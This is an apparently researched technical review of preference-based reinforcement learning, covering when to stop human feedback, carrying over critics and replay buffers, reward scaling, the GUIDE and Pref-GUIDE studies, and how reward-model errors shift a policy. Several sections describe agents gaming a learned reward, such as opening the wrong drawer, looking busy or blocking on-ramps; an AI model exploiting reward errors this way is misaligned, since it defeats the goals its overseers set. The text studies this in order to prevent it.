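Testing whether timing itself matters requires moving the stopping point while keeping the number of labels fixed. Bewley and Lecue (2022) did this in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, with one person and two simulated tasks. Their reward model is a tree of yes-or-no questions that sorts each situation into one of a few regions, each with a single reward, so a person can read what the model rewards. The limit was a little over 600 comparisons, or about an hour's work.

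Initially, the person gave feedback during the agent's first 100 attempts, and the reward stayed fixed after that. The agent soon scored well on the learned reward, but then its true performance gradually fell. In the first task, where the agent had to reach food in a maze with lava, the region with the highest reward extended beyond the food, and the agent sometimes stopped before reaching it. In the second, a lunar landing, the model rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, so the agent came down fast and crashed.

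Bewley and Lecue then spread the same number of labels over more of the training. This time performance didn't fall, and both agents did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The maze's best region now lay inside the food area, and the lander lost reward for descending too fast. With one person and one run per setting, some of the difference could be due to luck or to anything the person learned from the first run. But the trees show which mistakes the later labels corrected, so the result is more convincing than it would be from the scores alone.

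The early stop failed even though the schedule favoured late labels. Christiano et al. and Ziegler et al. collected fewer labels as training went on, but Bewley and Lecue made each batch larger than the last, because otherwise early attempts would appear in more comparisons than late ones. With 600 labels, 100 attempts and a batch after every ten attempts, their formula puts 5 labels in the first batch and 115 in the last. Even a large final batch covers only the behaviour the agent has reached by then, and Bewley and Lecue's agents kept changing afterwards.

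Most comparisons of feedback budgets mix the effect of fewer labels with the effect of stopping earlier. In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) halved the number of labels for simulated robot arms, which also made the feedback end earlier in training. With *PEBBLE* (2021), a method that learns from comparisons and reuses stored experience, the success rate fell from 98% to 94% at opening a drawer and from 100% to 80% at closing a door, and stayed at 80% at sweeping an object into a hole. When they added RUNE, their own method for encouraging exploration, the rate fell from 100% to 99% for the drawer, stayed at 100% for the door and fell from 100% to 90% for sweeping. These are averages of five runs that sometimes differed widely, and the labels came from a program that never made mistakes. The results suggest that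 stopping earlier with fewer labels can be acceptable in such tasks, but they don't show which of the two changes caused the losses.

In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) varied the number of labels the teacher gave but, within each task, always stopped feedback at the same episode. Cutting the labels from 500 to 50 lowered PEBBLE's average return during training from 74% to 21% of what the true reward achieved for a walking figure, and from 86% to 35% for a running cheetah. The number of labels therefore matters even when the stopping time doesn't change. Someone with few labels has to weigh getting a good reward model early against keeping some labels for later behaviour.

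### Rules for ending guidance

The simplest rule is to end feedback when the label budget runs out. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds the switch into its algorithm for simulated robot arms. While the budget lasts, a planner chooses each action by simulating possible futures with learned models. It favours futures where the predicted reward is high or the models' predictions differ. When the last label arrives, a separately learned policy starts choosing the actions instead.

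The change of mode makes sense, because exploring behaviour on which reward predictions disagree is most useful while someone can still label it. RUNE adds a bonus for the same kind of disagreement and shrinks it gradually over training. If feedback ends before the bonus has faded, the agent keeps earning extra reward for going where the reward model is least reliable. However, the switch in *UBP2* depends on the number of labels, not on whether the reward model is ready. It also puts a policy that has not yet chosen the robot's actions by itself in control just as the labels stop. Nabail and colleagues tested the method with individual parts switched off and with smaller label budgets, but they didn't vary the timing of the switch on its own, so their tests can't show whether it is well timed.

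*RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule based on progress for ending guidance in a language model's prompt, rather than human feedback. Throughout training, a second language model grades every answer against a list of criteria, giving a reward between 0 and 1. Early on, the method also adds some of the criteria that the answers keep missing to the prompt, then trains the model to produce the resulting better answers without seeing those criteria. This guidance ends once the reward has risen by 0.1 from its starting value.

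With a 4-billion-parameter model, this rule scored 59.5 on writing, about the same as a stopping step set by hand, and 64.5 on science, compared with 63.1 for the hand-set step. The exact stopping step seemed to matter little. In a test on health questions with a larger model, stopping the help at step 20, 40, 60 or 100 gave average scores between 72.0 and 73.1, compared with 71.1 for never stopping and 70.9 for giving no help at all.

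The same threshold would be risky for deciding when a human rater can leave. In *RISE-RL*, the grader stays and uses a fixed scale. Once a human rater leaves, the reward would come from the learned model, where a rise of 0.1 has no fixed meaning, and an agent exploiting the model's errors would also pass the threshold. The failures that Bewley and Lecue saw suggest checking how well the reward model handles new behaviour, for example by having it predict the last two minutes of feedback before training on them. If it does worse there than on earlier held-out feedback, the agent is probably still moving into situations that the model scores inaccurately, and the rater should stay if possible.

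### What the agent carries over

Training on the learned reward has to start from the old critic as well as the old policy. A new critic would initially give more or less random estimates, and a policy trained on them could quickly lose what it learned during the human feedback. Many algorithms also keep a second, slowly changing copy of the critic to stabilize the estimates, and the checkpoint should include that copy too.

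A critic trained on the live reward will misjudge values if the learned reward has a different scale. Suppose the live reward averaged 0.3 per step and the learned one averages 3. In a task without an end, with a γ of 0.99, the expected discounted return rises from 30 to 300, so the critic's estimates start out ten times too low. They may rise first for the actions the agent takes most often, making those actions look better than they are. Rescaling the learned reward avoids most of this. Updating the critic alone for a while before updating the policy also helps.

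The optimizer's state matters for a similar reason. Adam, a common optimizer, sets the size of each step from running averages of recent gradients, which indicate how each weight should change. If Adam starts without those averages, its first step moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, even when the evidence for the change is weak. But keeping the averages doesn't protect against a sudden change in reward size. If the gradients become ten times larger, Adam's steps grow to about five times their normal size within twenty updates under its usual settings, before the averages adjust.

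### Old rewards in the replay buffer

The replay buffer is harder to carry over because each step is stored with its reward. After a guidance phase like GUIDE's, the stored rewards include the person's live ratings, whereas new steps get predicted ones. Ten minutes of guidance produce 1,200 steps. If the buffer keeps every step and the algorithm samples evenly, half of the draws still come from the guidance phase after another ten minutes, and the average over those ten minutes is about 69%. The agent therefore trains mostly on old experience during that time, and the old rewards can conflict with the new ones.

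One solution is to relabel all past experience with the current reward model. *PEBBLE* does this whenever its reward model changes, as do Liang and colleagues. The stored rewards in these methods are only the output of an outdated model, so replacing them loses nothing. Once the reward model is frozen, relabeling once is enough.

Another option is to store no rewards and compute them whenever the algorithm draws a step, as Nabail and colleagues do. The rewards are then always current, which is important in *UBP2* because its reward model keeps training on the old labels after the budget runs out. But this takes far more predictions. With batches of 512 steps, the size Liang and colleagues use, three updates take more predictions than relabelling all 1,200 steps once.

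The third option, keeping the stored rewards, is more attractive when they are live ratings, because the person's own judgements may contain details that the reward model missed. However, the ratings also reflect the person's changing standards. If wandering earned 0.6 in the second minute and the frozen model now gives it 0.1, the agent learns from both numbers, and the old rating can keep it wandering. If the reward model was trained on comparisons, its rewards also aren't on the same scale as the ratings.

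Relabelling is therefore the safer default, with the original ratings saved separately in case someone wants to refit the reward model later. For this, the buffer should store the person's rating and the game's reward separately so that one can change without the other. It also has to keep steps in order, because GUIDE's reward model predicts from three consecutive images.

Algorithms that learn only from fresh experience avoid the problem. Christiano and colleagues chose this kind partly because it works better when the reward changes. If the algorithm has a critic, the critic still needs time to adjust.

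### The scale and level of the learned reward

A network trained to predict ratings, like GUIDE's, produces rewards on the same scale as the ratings. When a network is trained on comparisons, the scale depends on how consistently the evaluator chose between clips, not on how many of the game's points a good step is worth. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward difference of 1 between two clips predicts a 73% chance that the evaluator prefers the higher-reward clip, and doubling all the rewards raises that to 88%, so some scales fit the labels better than others. If a scripted teacher never contradicts itself, larger rewards always fit better, and they keep growing until something in the training procedure stops them.

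If the learned reward is the only reward, its scale affects how fast the policy changes during training but not which policy is best. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to a standard deviation of 0.05 so that they could keep the training settings they used with the true reward. If the agent also receives the game's reward, the scale determines which of the two it mostly follows.

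The reward's level, which comparisons don't determine, can also change the best policy. An episode in the maze lasts at most 30 steps. Suppose a learned reward starts from the correct values, 10 points for the treasure and minus 1 per step, but adds an extra 1.5 points at every step.

| Episode | True total | Total with the extra 1.5 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the treasure at step 5 | 5 | 12.5 |
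| Finds the treasure at step 30 | −20 | 25 |
| Wanders to the end | −30 | 15 |

The agent now gets more reward for wandering than for finding the treasure quickly, and the most for waiting beside the treasure and taking it on the last step. Discounting with a γ of 0.99 doesn't help much, as wandering still earns about 13.0 and the quick find about 12.1. Delay increases the agent's total reward when the extra is above 1 point per step, and wandering beats the find at step 5 when it is above 1.4. Between those values, an agent could still reach the treasure every time while taking longer and longer, so someone checking only the success rate would miss the problem. If the constant is too low instead, the agent gains from ending the episode early, even by failing.

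Metcalf and colleagues note that fixed-length clips are harmful with simulated evaluators when the true reward is a constant penalty per step. Any two such clips have the same total reward, so the evaluator calls every pair a tie, and the model never learns that each step is penalized, no matter how many of these comparisons it gets.

Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings. When a simulated robot fell over, it received a penalty and the episode continued. In the maze, every episode could run for all 30 steps, with no reward or penalty for the steps after the agent finds the treasure. The extra 1.5 per step would then add 45 points to every episode, so an episode with a quick find would score 50 and one spent wandering would score 15, which restores the true gap of 35. But the reward model would need some training on what happens after the treasure, or its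 scores for those steps would be guesses.

Normalizing the learned reward to an average of zero doesn't solve the problem in a task that can end early. If the average comes from the guidance phase, a more skilled agent gets a positive reward at most steps and again gains from prolonging the task. Recalculating the average during training makes the same behaviour earn less as the agent improves. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this shift by always measuring the average and variance on texts from the original language model. Liang and colleagues limit each predicted reward to between −1 and 1, but this doesn't center the rewards on zero, so the model could still give 0.9 at every step.

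Such a limit is sure to prevent a net gain from wandering only if the game keeps subtracting 1 point per step, so it matters whether GUIDE's agents still received the game's reward after the switch. Zhang and colleagues write that the trained network "stands in for the human", which suggests that it replaced only the human's ratings and that the game's reward stayed. But they don't state this outright in their description of the method, and neither do Ji and Chen in their account of the two phases. Normalization matters less for GUIDE, whose network imitates ratings between −1 and 1. Pref-GUIDE's network learns from comparisons, and Ji and Chen give no rule for matching its output to the old ratings when they describe how they train each evaluator's model. Anyone repeating these experiments has to decide whether to keep the game's reward and how to normalize the network's output, and should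 report both choices.

A simple way to put the model's outputs on the same scale as the human ratings is to use the recorded session. If the ratings have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the model's outputs for the same steps have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the converted reward is 0.1 + 0.4 × (output − 4) / 2. An output of 6 becomes 0.5. Clipping the result to between −1 and 1 restores the original limits. The converted rewards are as generous on average as the evaluator's ratings, so the conversion still needs checking against whole episodes.

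### A checklist for the switch

1. Test the reward model on the newest feedback before training on it. If it does badly there, extend the session or save some labels for a later round.
2. Save the policy, the critic and any second copy, the optimizer state, the replay buffer and the reward model with its image encoder, all from the same moment.
3. Score this checkpoint by the true reward, so that later results have a starting point.
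4. Decide whether the game's own reward stays, and write down the exact sum the agent will receive.
5. Fix the scale and level of the learned reward using the recorded session, and don't recalculate them during training.
6. Add up the reward for a quick success, a slow success, an early failure and an episode that runs out of time. If the order is wrong, correct the level or remove early endings.
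7. Relabel the replay buffer, keeping the original ratings in a separate field.
8. Turn off any bonus for visiting behaviour on which the reward models disagree.
9. Update the critic alone until its estimates settle, then let the policy train.

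## What agents gained after the people left: GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE

Scoring an agent at the switch lets us distinguish what it learned from a person and what it learned afterwards. In GUIDE, Zhang and colleagues kept tracking agents for ten minutes after the switch. In Pref-GUIDE, Ji and Chen did so for up to fifty. In both studies, the best agents with a learned reward did better in the two harder games than agents trained only on the game's reward. But both papers plot their results as curves, and the few numbers in the text cover both phases together. The clearest evidence about the second phase comes from comparing agents that started it from the same point.

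### Three games and fifty untrained volunteers

In Bowling, the agent chooses where to release the ball, how far it rolls before curving and which way it curves. The agent earns a point per pin, and an episode lasts ten rolls. In Find Treasure, the maze game, the agent chooses points to move to and a separate planner walks it to each one. 1v1 Hide-and-Seek has the same controls, view and rewards, but the target is a scripted opponent that runs away when the agent comes near. Zhang and colleagues measure success in these two navigation games as the share of test episodes in which the agent reaches its target. They tested each saved agent on 100 episodes in the navigation games but only one game of Bowling.

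The 50 volunteers were adults who knew nothing about the games or the algorithms, and their only instruction was to judge how well the agent was doing. They first took six short cognitive tests, such as picking out a rotated shape or clicking when the screen changed colour. Both studies report results for all the volunteers (All 50) and for the 15 with the highest test scores (Top 15).

The Top 15 is a rough selection. Each test had six trials, and in three of the tests the volunteer chose between three options, so guessing would get two of the six right on average in those tests. Zhang and colleagues report a significant link between test ranking and the agents' performance, with a p-value of 0.001. But they give the Pearson correlation as 7.522, and it can't be greater than 1. The error appears in both the conference version and the preprint, so the strength of the link is unknown.

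Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with four baselines. Two were standard algorithms that received only the game's reward: DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), the actor-critic algorithm that GUIDE uses, and SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), which also encourages the policy to vary its actions. The third was a version of Deep TAMER that can handle continuous actions and learns only from human feedback. The fourth used a reward that experts wrote for the navigation games. The agent receives it for exploring while the target is out of sight and for getting closer once it is visible. Zhang and colleagues treat this baseline as an upper limit for GUIDE because its reward has no noise or delay.

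### GUIDE's ten minutes of automated training

In Bowling, all the methods performed about equally well, with GUIDE slightly ahead of DDPG. In the navigation games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than DDPG's and 50% higher than continuous Deep TAMER's. These figures seem to refer to the Top 15, because Zhang and colleagues then describe the average of all 50 separately. That average was also well above plain reinforcement learning, and it beat continuous Deep TAMER by up to 40 points. The 30% and 50% are probably percentage points as well. If DDPG succeeded 40% of the time, a 30-point lead would put GUIDE at 70%, while a 30% relative gain would put it at 52%.

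*Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets* (2024), a press release from Duke University's Pratt School of Engineering, describes the 30% as a gain over the best human-guided methods, but the paper reports it as a gain over DDPG, which uses no human guidance.

None of these figures measures what happened after the switch. Zhang and colleagues add that GUIDE reached the same level as the standard algorithms in half the training time, but the figures are still consistent with either a large or a small gain after the person left. Suppose DDPG ends at 40% after 20 minutes and GUIDE reaches 40% after ten, just as the person leaves. If the 30-point lead occurred at the end, GUIDE finished at 70% and gained 30 points from automated training. If it occurred at the switch, when DDPG might still have been at 10%, GUIDE could have finished at 45% and gained only five points.

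GUIDE's lead over continuous Deep TAMER is even weaker evidence about the second phase. GUIDE's agents received the game's reward, added up rewards over time and learned from continuous ratings. The Deep TAMER agents had no game reward, treated feedback as a complete assessment of each action and learned from the older good, neutral and bad buttons. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the central contribution of research on live feedback was recognizing that such feedback is not a reward in the usual sense. GUIDE's results show that adding ratings to a game's reward can still work well, but they don't show which of the three differences produced its lead.

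Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of the maze the agents uncovered during an episode, which hints at what the volunteers taught them. After two minutes of feedback, agents guided by the Top 15 already explored more efficiently than DDPG agents. They kept learning to explore faster during the first ten minutes, but both kinds of agent eventually explored at a similar rate. If the volunteers mainly taught the agents to explore better, much of that benefit came early, and the learned reward would have had to help with something else, such as heading straight for a treasure once it was in view.

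### Pref-GUIDE's longer second phase

Ji and Chen ran the second phase for longer. Their agents had 5 minutes of human guidance followed by 15 minutes of automated training in Bowling, and 10 minutes followed by 50 in the navigation games. The human guidance came from GUIDE's recordings, although Zhang and colleagues report 10 minutes of feedback for every game, including Bowling. Ji and Chen don't explain the difference.

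The Pref-GUIDE paper compares three learned reward models. GUIDE's network predicts ratings, Pref-GUIDE Individual learns from comparisons within one person's session, and Pref-GUIDE Voting learns from the combined votes of 50 Individual models. The paper also reports results for DDPG trained with the game's reward alone and, in the navigation games, with the expert-written reward. Each result is an average over five random seeds.

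This design isolates the second phase better than GUIDE's, because GUIDE and both versions of Pref-GUIDE continued from the same checkpoints. Any difference between them therefore arose after human feedback stopped.

| Comparison | Top 15 | All 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual against GUIDE | Ahead in all three games | Slightly behind in Find Treasure |
| Voting against GUIDE | Ahead in all three games | Ahead in all three games |
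| Voting against the expert-written reward | Ahead in both navigation games | Ahead in both navigation games |

One agent can outperform another without having improved. If both start at a 50% success rate, a ten-point lead could mean that they rose to 70% and 60% or that they fell to 45% and 35%. The curves show which happened, but Ji and Chen don't state the success rates in the text. They call Individual's lead among the Top 15 significant without reporting a statistical test.

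In Find Treasure, Individual was slightly behind GUIDE across All 50 volunteers but beat it among the Top 15. Since the Top 15 make up 30% of the volunteers, Individual must have trailed by more among the other 35. For example, if it led by 5 points among the Top 15 and trailed by 1 point overall, it trailed by about 3.6 points among the rest. So for those 35 volunteers as a group, turning ratings into comparisons made the maze agent worse than simply predicting the ratings did. Someone with a single evaluator of unknown skill can't assume that comparisons will help.

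Ji and Chen blame noise and bias in the weaker evaluators' feedback. That is plausible, because one stray rating ends up in many labels, whereas a regression averages it with other ratings of similar behaviour.

Voting did about equally well for both groups, while every other method that used human feedback did better with the Top 15. Ji and Chen conclude that voting filters out the noise from less consistent evaluators. But as they describe the method, all 50 models vote on every pair, regardless of who guided the agent. If this was also true for the Top 15 results, both groups' agents trained on much the same reward and differed mainly in their starting checkpoints. The similar scores would then mean that having a better checkpoint stopped mattering during the second phase. Measuring how much harm poor evaluators do would require comparing a vote by only the bottom 15 with a vote by only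 the top 15.

Ji and Chen's most striking result is that Voting outperformed the expert-written reward, which was supposed to be close to the best achievable. It shows that the combined judgement of 50 beginners can produce a better training signal than one reasonable attempt by experts, but it doesn't rule out experts writing a better reward. If theirs measures straight-line distance, for instance, it would reward an agent for pressing against a wall with the treasure on the other side. Unlike the other agent, the Voting agent had also already received ten minutes of live human guidance.

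### Which parts of Pref-GUIDE mattered

Ji and Chen removed parts of the method one at a time, using only the Top 15. Pref-GUIDE Individual did noticeably worse when it compared ratings from anywhere in the session instead of within a ten-sample window. It also did worse without the tie range, when it treated even tiny differences between ratings as preferences.

The window result is better evidence of changing standards than the maps of conflicting ratings. If a volunteer had rated just as erratically throughout, comparisons across eight minutes would have been as reliable as comparisons across three seconds, and the unrestricted version would have had far more pairs to learn from. It still did worse, which suggests that the volunteer's expectations or attention shifted slowly. The test only compares training with and without the window, so it doesn't show that five seconds is the best length.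 It also doesn't show that the window helps with weaker evaluators, for whom Individual lost to GUIDE in the maze.

Ji and Chen found that replacing Voting's soft labels with a plain majority vote produced worse agents in all three games. Pooling everyone's comparisons beat voting only in Bowling, where the conflict between ratings of similar behaviour was least obvious, so pooling probably did less damage. Training 50 models may not be worth the extra work for a simple task on which people largely agree.

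Ji and Chen then counted how often the models from each group of volunteers voted for the winning side.

| Group | Share of evaluators | Bowling | Find Treasure | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 30% | 30.78% | 29.85% | 30.96% |
| Middle 20 | 40% | 39.22% | 40.38% | 40.08% |
| Bottom 15 | 30% | 30.00% | 29.77% | 28.96% |

Each group's share of the winning votes is close to its size, so the bottom group's models probably weren't voting at random while the others voted well. If the bottom group had agreed with the winner half the time and the other models 80% of the time, the bottom group would have cast about 21% of the winning votes.

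However, equal shares don't show that the votes were good, because the shares would also be proportional if all 50 models voted at random. The evidence that the votes weren't random is the agents' performance and a few examples from Find Treasure. In those examples, the votes favored an agent that explored over one that stalled near the start, and agents that moved towards a visible treasure over those that moved away. The votes didn't clearly favor either of two agents that explored equally well.

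It also isn't clear from the table why the bottom group's own agents did worse under the other methods, if that group's models vote about as well as the top group's. Low scorers may do the most harm while they are guiding the agent, for example by reacting too late, and their agents may never catch up. Or most pairs may be easy, so that even a poor model usually agrees with the majority and the difference in skill shows only on the few hard pairs.

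### The price of fifty opinions

GUIDE and Individual train each agent on one person's ten minutes of feedback. Voting uses everyone's, which comes to 500 minutes in each navigation game. Voting's lead over GUIDE therefore combines the effects of comparisons, voting and fifty times as much human feedback. The pooled model had the same feedback as Voting and did worse in the navigation games, so the amount of data can't fully explain Voting's lead there. But Ji and Chen didn't average the predictions of 50 GUIDE networks, which would have shown whether that lead depends on comparisons.

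A full run in the maze takes an hour, so six volunteers working in ten-minute shifts could rate one agent live from beginning to end. This would remove the post-guidance phase and take about an eighth of the human time that Voting needs. Voting saves human time when many agents share the reward model's feedback, as the 50 agents did here. For a single agent, live shifts would be the natural alternative, but Ji and Chen didn't test them.

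### The game's own reward as a rival explanation

Once an agent finds the treasure in half of its episodes, DDPG can learn from the game's reward alone, which is 10 points at the end of each successful episode. That reward probably stayed on after the switch to the learned reward model. If it did, some of the later improvement would have happened without the model.

The sizes of the rewards make this a real concern. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent reaches its target on the last of four steps. The game's rewards total 7 points, and the learned network's predictions total 0.84. The predictions could still matter on the earlier steps, where the game's penalty is constant. But once the agent reaches the target regularly, the reward for doing so is large enough to account for much of its learning.

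Neither study's DDPG baseline removes this doubt, because those agents trained on the game's reward from the start. They had no human-guided checkpoint and found the target less often early in training. The missing control is an agent that starts from GUIDE's checkpoint and continues with the game's reward alone. If that agent improved as much as GUIDE's did, the reward model would have added nothing.

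This objection applies less to the gap between GUIDE and Voting. If both had the same game reward and the same checkpoints, only the learned rewards can explain why one did better. So the reward model does affect the outcome, but a poor one may be no better than none, or even worse.

A more recent study makes part of the missing comparison. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one policy on the task's reward, R_env, and another on

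R_env + λ × learned human reward

where λ sets how much the human part counts. It runs both in the same environment over several scenes and random seeds, and measures safety as well as success at the task. It also varies how the reward model learns, using preferences alone, preferences with people's reasons, and both with regularization, which restrains the model from fitting its data too closely. For GUIDE's question, both policies would also have to start from a checkpoint trained with live feedback.

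### Two test trajectories and one hour

Zhang and colleagues test their feedback network on two trajectories it hadn't trained on. Its predictions range from −0.41 to −0.27 for four steps in which the agent doesn't reach its target, and from 0.17 to 0.28 for four steps in which it does. The higher predictions for the successful steps are encouraging, but the predictions vary little within each trajectory. In another example, a volunteer's ratings of four steps ranged from −0.61 to 0.61.

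Two examples are too few to estimate an error rate, and Zhang and colleagues don't report the network's error on the trajectories they held back from its training. They also say it is still an open question how the network interprets the agent's behaviour.

Boyuan Chen, who leads the Duke laboratory behind both studies, argues in the Pratt School's press release that a coach can be a worse player than the person they coach, because judging whether someone is improving is much easier than mastering a skill. That explains why untrained volunteers could guide the agents. But a human coach keeps watching as the player improves, while the network has to score the improved agent using what it learned from the agent's early play.

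The 50 minutes of automated training are also too short to show whether the gains would last. Pref-GUIDE's best agents stayed ahead throughout, but at two decisions per second, 50 minutes allows only about 6,000 decisions. That is 200 full-length episodes, or somewhat more if the agent finishes some early. Knox and Stone trained agents to drive up a hill over 4,000 episodes, and many drove well before their performance collapsed.

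Pref-GUIDE also doesn't repeat GUIDE's experiment with new people. Ji and Chen also co-wrote GUIDE, and all their Pref-GUIDE runs use its 50 volunteers, games and checkpoints. Their five seeds show how much the automated phase varies from run to run, but not what would happen if the same person guided another agent on another day. If the volunteers' instructions or the fixed delay correction distorted the ratings, the distortion affects both studies.

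Other researchers can check the second phase without recruiting anyone, because Ji (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE Dataset*, released a 31.2 GB archive of checkpoints that anyone may reuse with credit. The most informative use would be to continue training from those checkpoints with the game's reward alone, and to run both that version and Voting for much longer than an hour.

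## How errors in the reward model change the policy

A run much longer than an hour would give the reward model's errors more time to change what the agent does. The change happens in small steps, each of which can look like normal training.

After a short feedback session, the reward model is fairly accurate only on behaviour like that in the recordings. It still scores all other behaviour, because a network produces an output for any input. As the policy shifts towards whatever scores high, its behaviour becomes less like the recordings, and the reward model's errors tend to grow. The next update uses these less accurate scores and moves the policy further from the recorded behaviour.

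*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows this process in a task where the policy makes one decision, choosing a point in a square. The true reward has many peaks and dips across the square. The starting policy chose points around the centre, and a very small network learned a reward from comparisons between those points. As the policy moved away from the centre, the network soon became worse at ranking pairs of points that the policy was then choosing. The true reward the policy earned rose at first and then fell.

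Hand-written rewards can fail in the same way. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The training reward is average speed, and the true reward is the negative of total travel time. The two rise and fall together when people drive normally. But cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under ordinary driving to about −57,000.

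### How a critic spreads one wrong reward

In a task with many steps, a wrong reward also affects decisions made long before the agent receives it. The critic causes this, because it estimates the value of a state from the reward there and the value of the next state:

new estimate = reward + γ × estimate for the next state

In an invented example, a maze has three places. A junction leads to a passage, which leads to a corner, where the episode ends. The true reward is 0 at all three. The reward model correctly gives the junction and the passage a reward of 0, but it gives the corner a reward of 1 because the agent never went there while the volunteer was watching. With a γ of 0.9, the critic's estimates for heading towards the corner change as follows.

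| Round of updates | Junction | Passage | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Suppose another route from the junction has a true return of 0.5, which the critic estimates correctly. The agent prefers that route at first, but after three rounds it heads for the corner instead. Its behaviour has changed at the junction, where the volunteer may have rated it many times. The reward model makes no error there, so someone who checked its scores only at the junction would find nothing wrong.

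If the agent can stay in the corner and collect the reward at every step, the corner's value rises to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, and the junction's to 8.1. With a γ of 0, the error would affect only the corner's value, but the agent could not plan a route to a distant treasure.

Small changes in an agent's actions can also add up to large changes in the states it reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. They show a policy that usually gives only slightly less insulin than the starting policy but leaves patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Comparing the two policies one action at a time would make them look similar.

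### How strongly training favours a high score

Many training methods, especially for language models, include a penalty for leaving the starting policy. They maximize

average learned reward − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the actions the new policy takes, and it is zero if the policy hasn't changed. A large β heavily penalizes moving away from the old policy.

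The best policy for this objective has a simple form. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another can't improve the result, so reward − β × ln(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every outcome. Rearranging gives

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula but multiply the reward by β instead of dividing by it, so a larger β means stronger training in their paper and weaker training here.

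In this invented example, a robot has to open a particular drawer. At the start it succeeds 17% of the time, opens the wrong drawer 14% of the time and achieves nothing 69% of the time. The reward model gives these outcomes 0.70, 0.75 and 0.20, so it rates opening the wrong drawer, which looks like success, slightly above actual success. Each outcome's weight in the new policy is its starting probability times e^(reward/β). With a β of 0.2, the weights are 0.17 × e^3.5 = 5.63, 0.14 × e^3.75 = 5.95 and 0.69 × e^1 = 1.88. They add up to 13.46, so the new success rate is 5.63 / 13.46, or 42%.

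| β | Success | Plausible-looking failure | Plain failure | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17% | 14% | 69% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 27% | 44% | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 42% | 44% | 14% | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 31% | 69% | under 1% | 0.73 |
| 0.02 | 9% | 91% | under 1% | 0.75 |

As β falls, an outcome becomes more common as long as its learned reward is above the current average. The average starts at 0.36, so success and the wrong-drawer outcome both become more common at first, while plain failure becomes rarer. Once few plain failures are left, the wrong-drawer outcome can become more common only by replacing successes. The success rate peaks at about 44% near β = 0.14, where the average learned reward reaches 0.70, the learned reward for success. As β falls further, the average learned reward keeps rising while the true success rate falls.

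Checking the success rate early would not reveal the problem, because at a β of 0.2 it has more than doubled, even though the robot opens the wrong drawer three times as often as before. If the scores of 0.70 and 0.75 were swapped, success would rise throughout, and the robot would open the wrong drawer more often at first and then less often. The outcome of strong training thus depends on a difference of 0.05, which a reward model with a typical error of 0.1 could easily reverse.

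The formula describes the best policy for a given β but not how training reaches it. It also only reweights outcomes that the starting policy already produces, whereas training can create new ones. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) still used it in *CRITICHACK* to predict which failures would become more common when they trained robot policies.

Without a penalty, a longer run has roughly the same effect as a smaller β, but the order of events can differ. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) analyses policy gradient, the standard way to train a policy by making high-scoring outcomes more likely. In the simplest case, the push on each outcome is its probability times the difference between its score and the average. In the drawer example, the initial push is 0.17 × (0.70 − 0.36) = 0.058 for success and 0.14 × (0.75 − 0.36) = 0.055 for the wrong drawer. Success gets the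 bigger push at first, despite its lower score, because it is more common. A short run may therefore end before the wrong drawer starts to replace success.

### When the agent runs out of easy gains

The true reward can also rise and then fall even if the agent never does anything unfamiliar. Suppose an agent has 30 steps and can spend each one searching, looking busy or standing idle. Only searching earns true reward, at 1 per step. The reward model correctly gives 1 for searching but also gives 1.2 for looking busy. An agent that starts idle and increases both activities in proportion to their scores reaches about 14 steps of searching and 16 of looking busy. With no idle steps left, it can raise its learned reward further only by replacing searching with looking busy. The true reward, which had risen from 0 to about 14, then falls back to 0. If looking busy scored 0.8, the agent would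 replace it with searching instead, and the true reward would rise to 30.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a general version of this explanation. If each policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state, the possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides, and a reward corresponds to a direction in that space. When the learned and true rewards point less than 90 degrees apart, training raises both until the policy reaches a side of the shape. Further training can only move the policy along that side, which may lower the true reward.

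Karwowski and colleagues also tested how often the true reward rises and then falls in small simulated environments, using randomly generated true rewards and imperfect substitutes for them. This happened in 19.3% of the experiments, which shows that an imperfect reward doesn't always lead to a decline, even under strong training. The figure isn't an estimate of the risk for a reward model trained on human feedback, because that model's errors aren't random in the same way.

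### What different errors do

Random noise affects training differently depending on when it enters. Fresh noise in each reward that averaged zero would slow learning, but it would tend to cancel out over many steps. Noise in the volunteer's ratings can become a fixed error in the frozen model, which then gives the same wrong score every time the agent repeats a behaviour, so more training can't average the error out.

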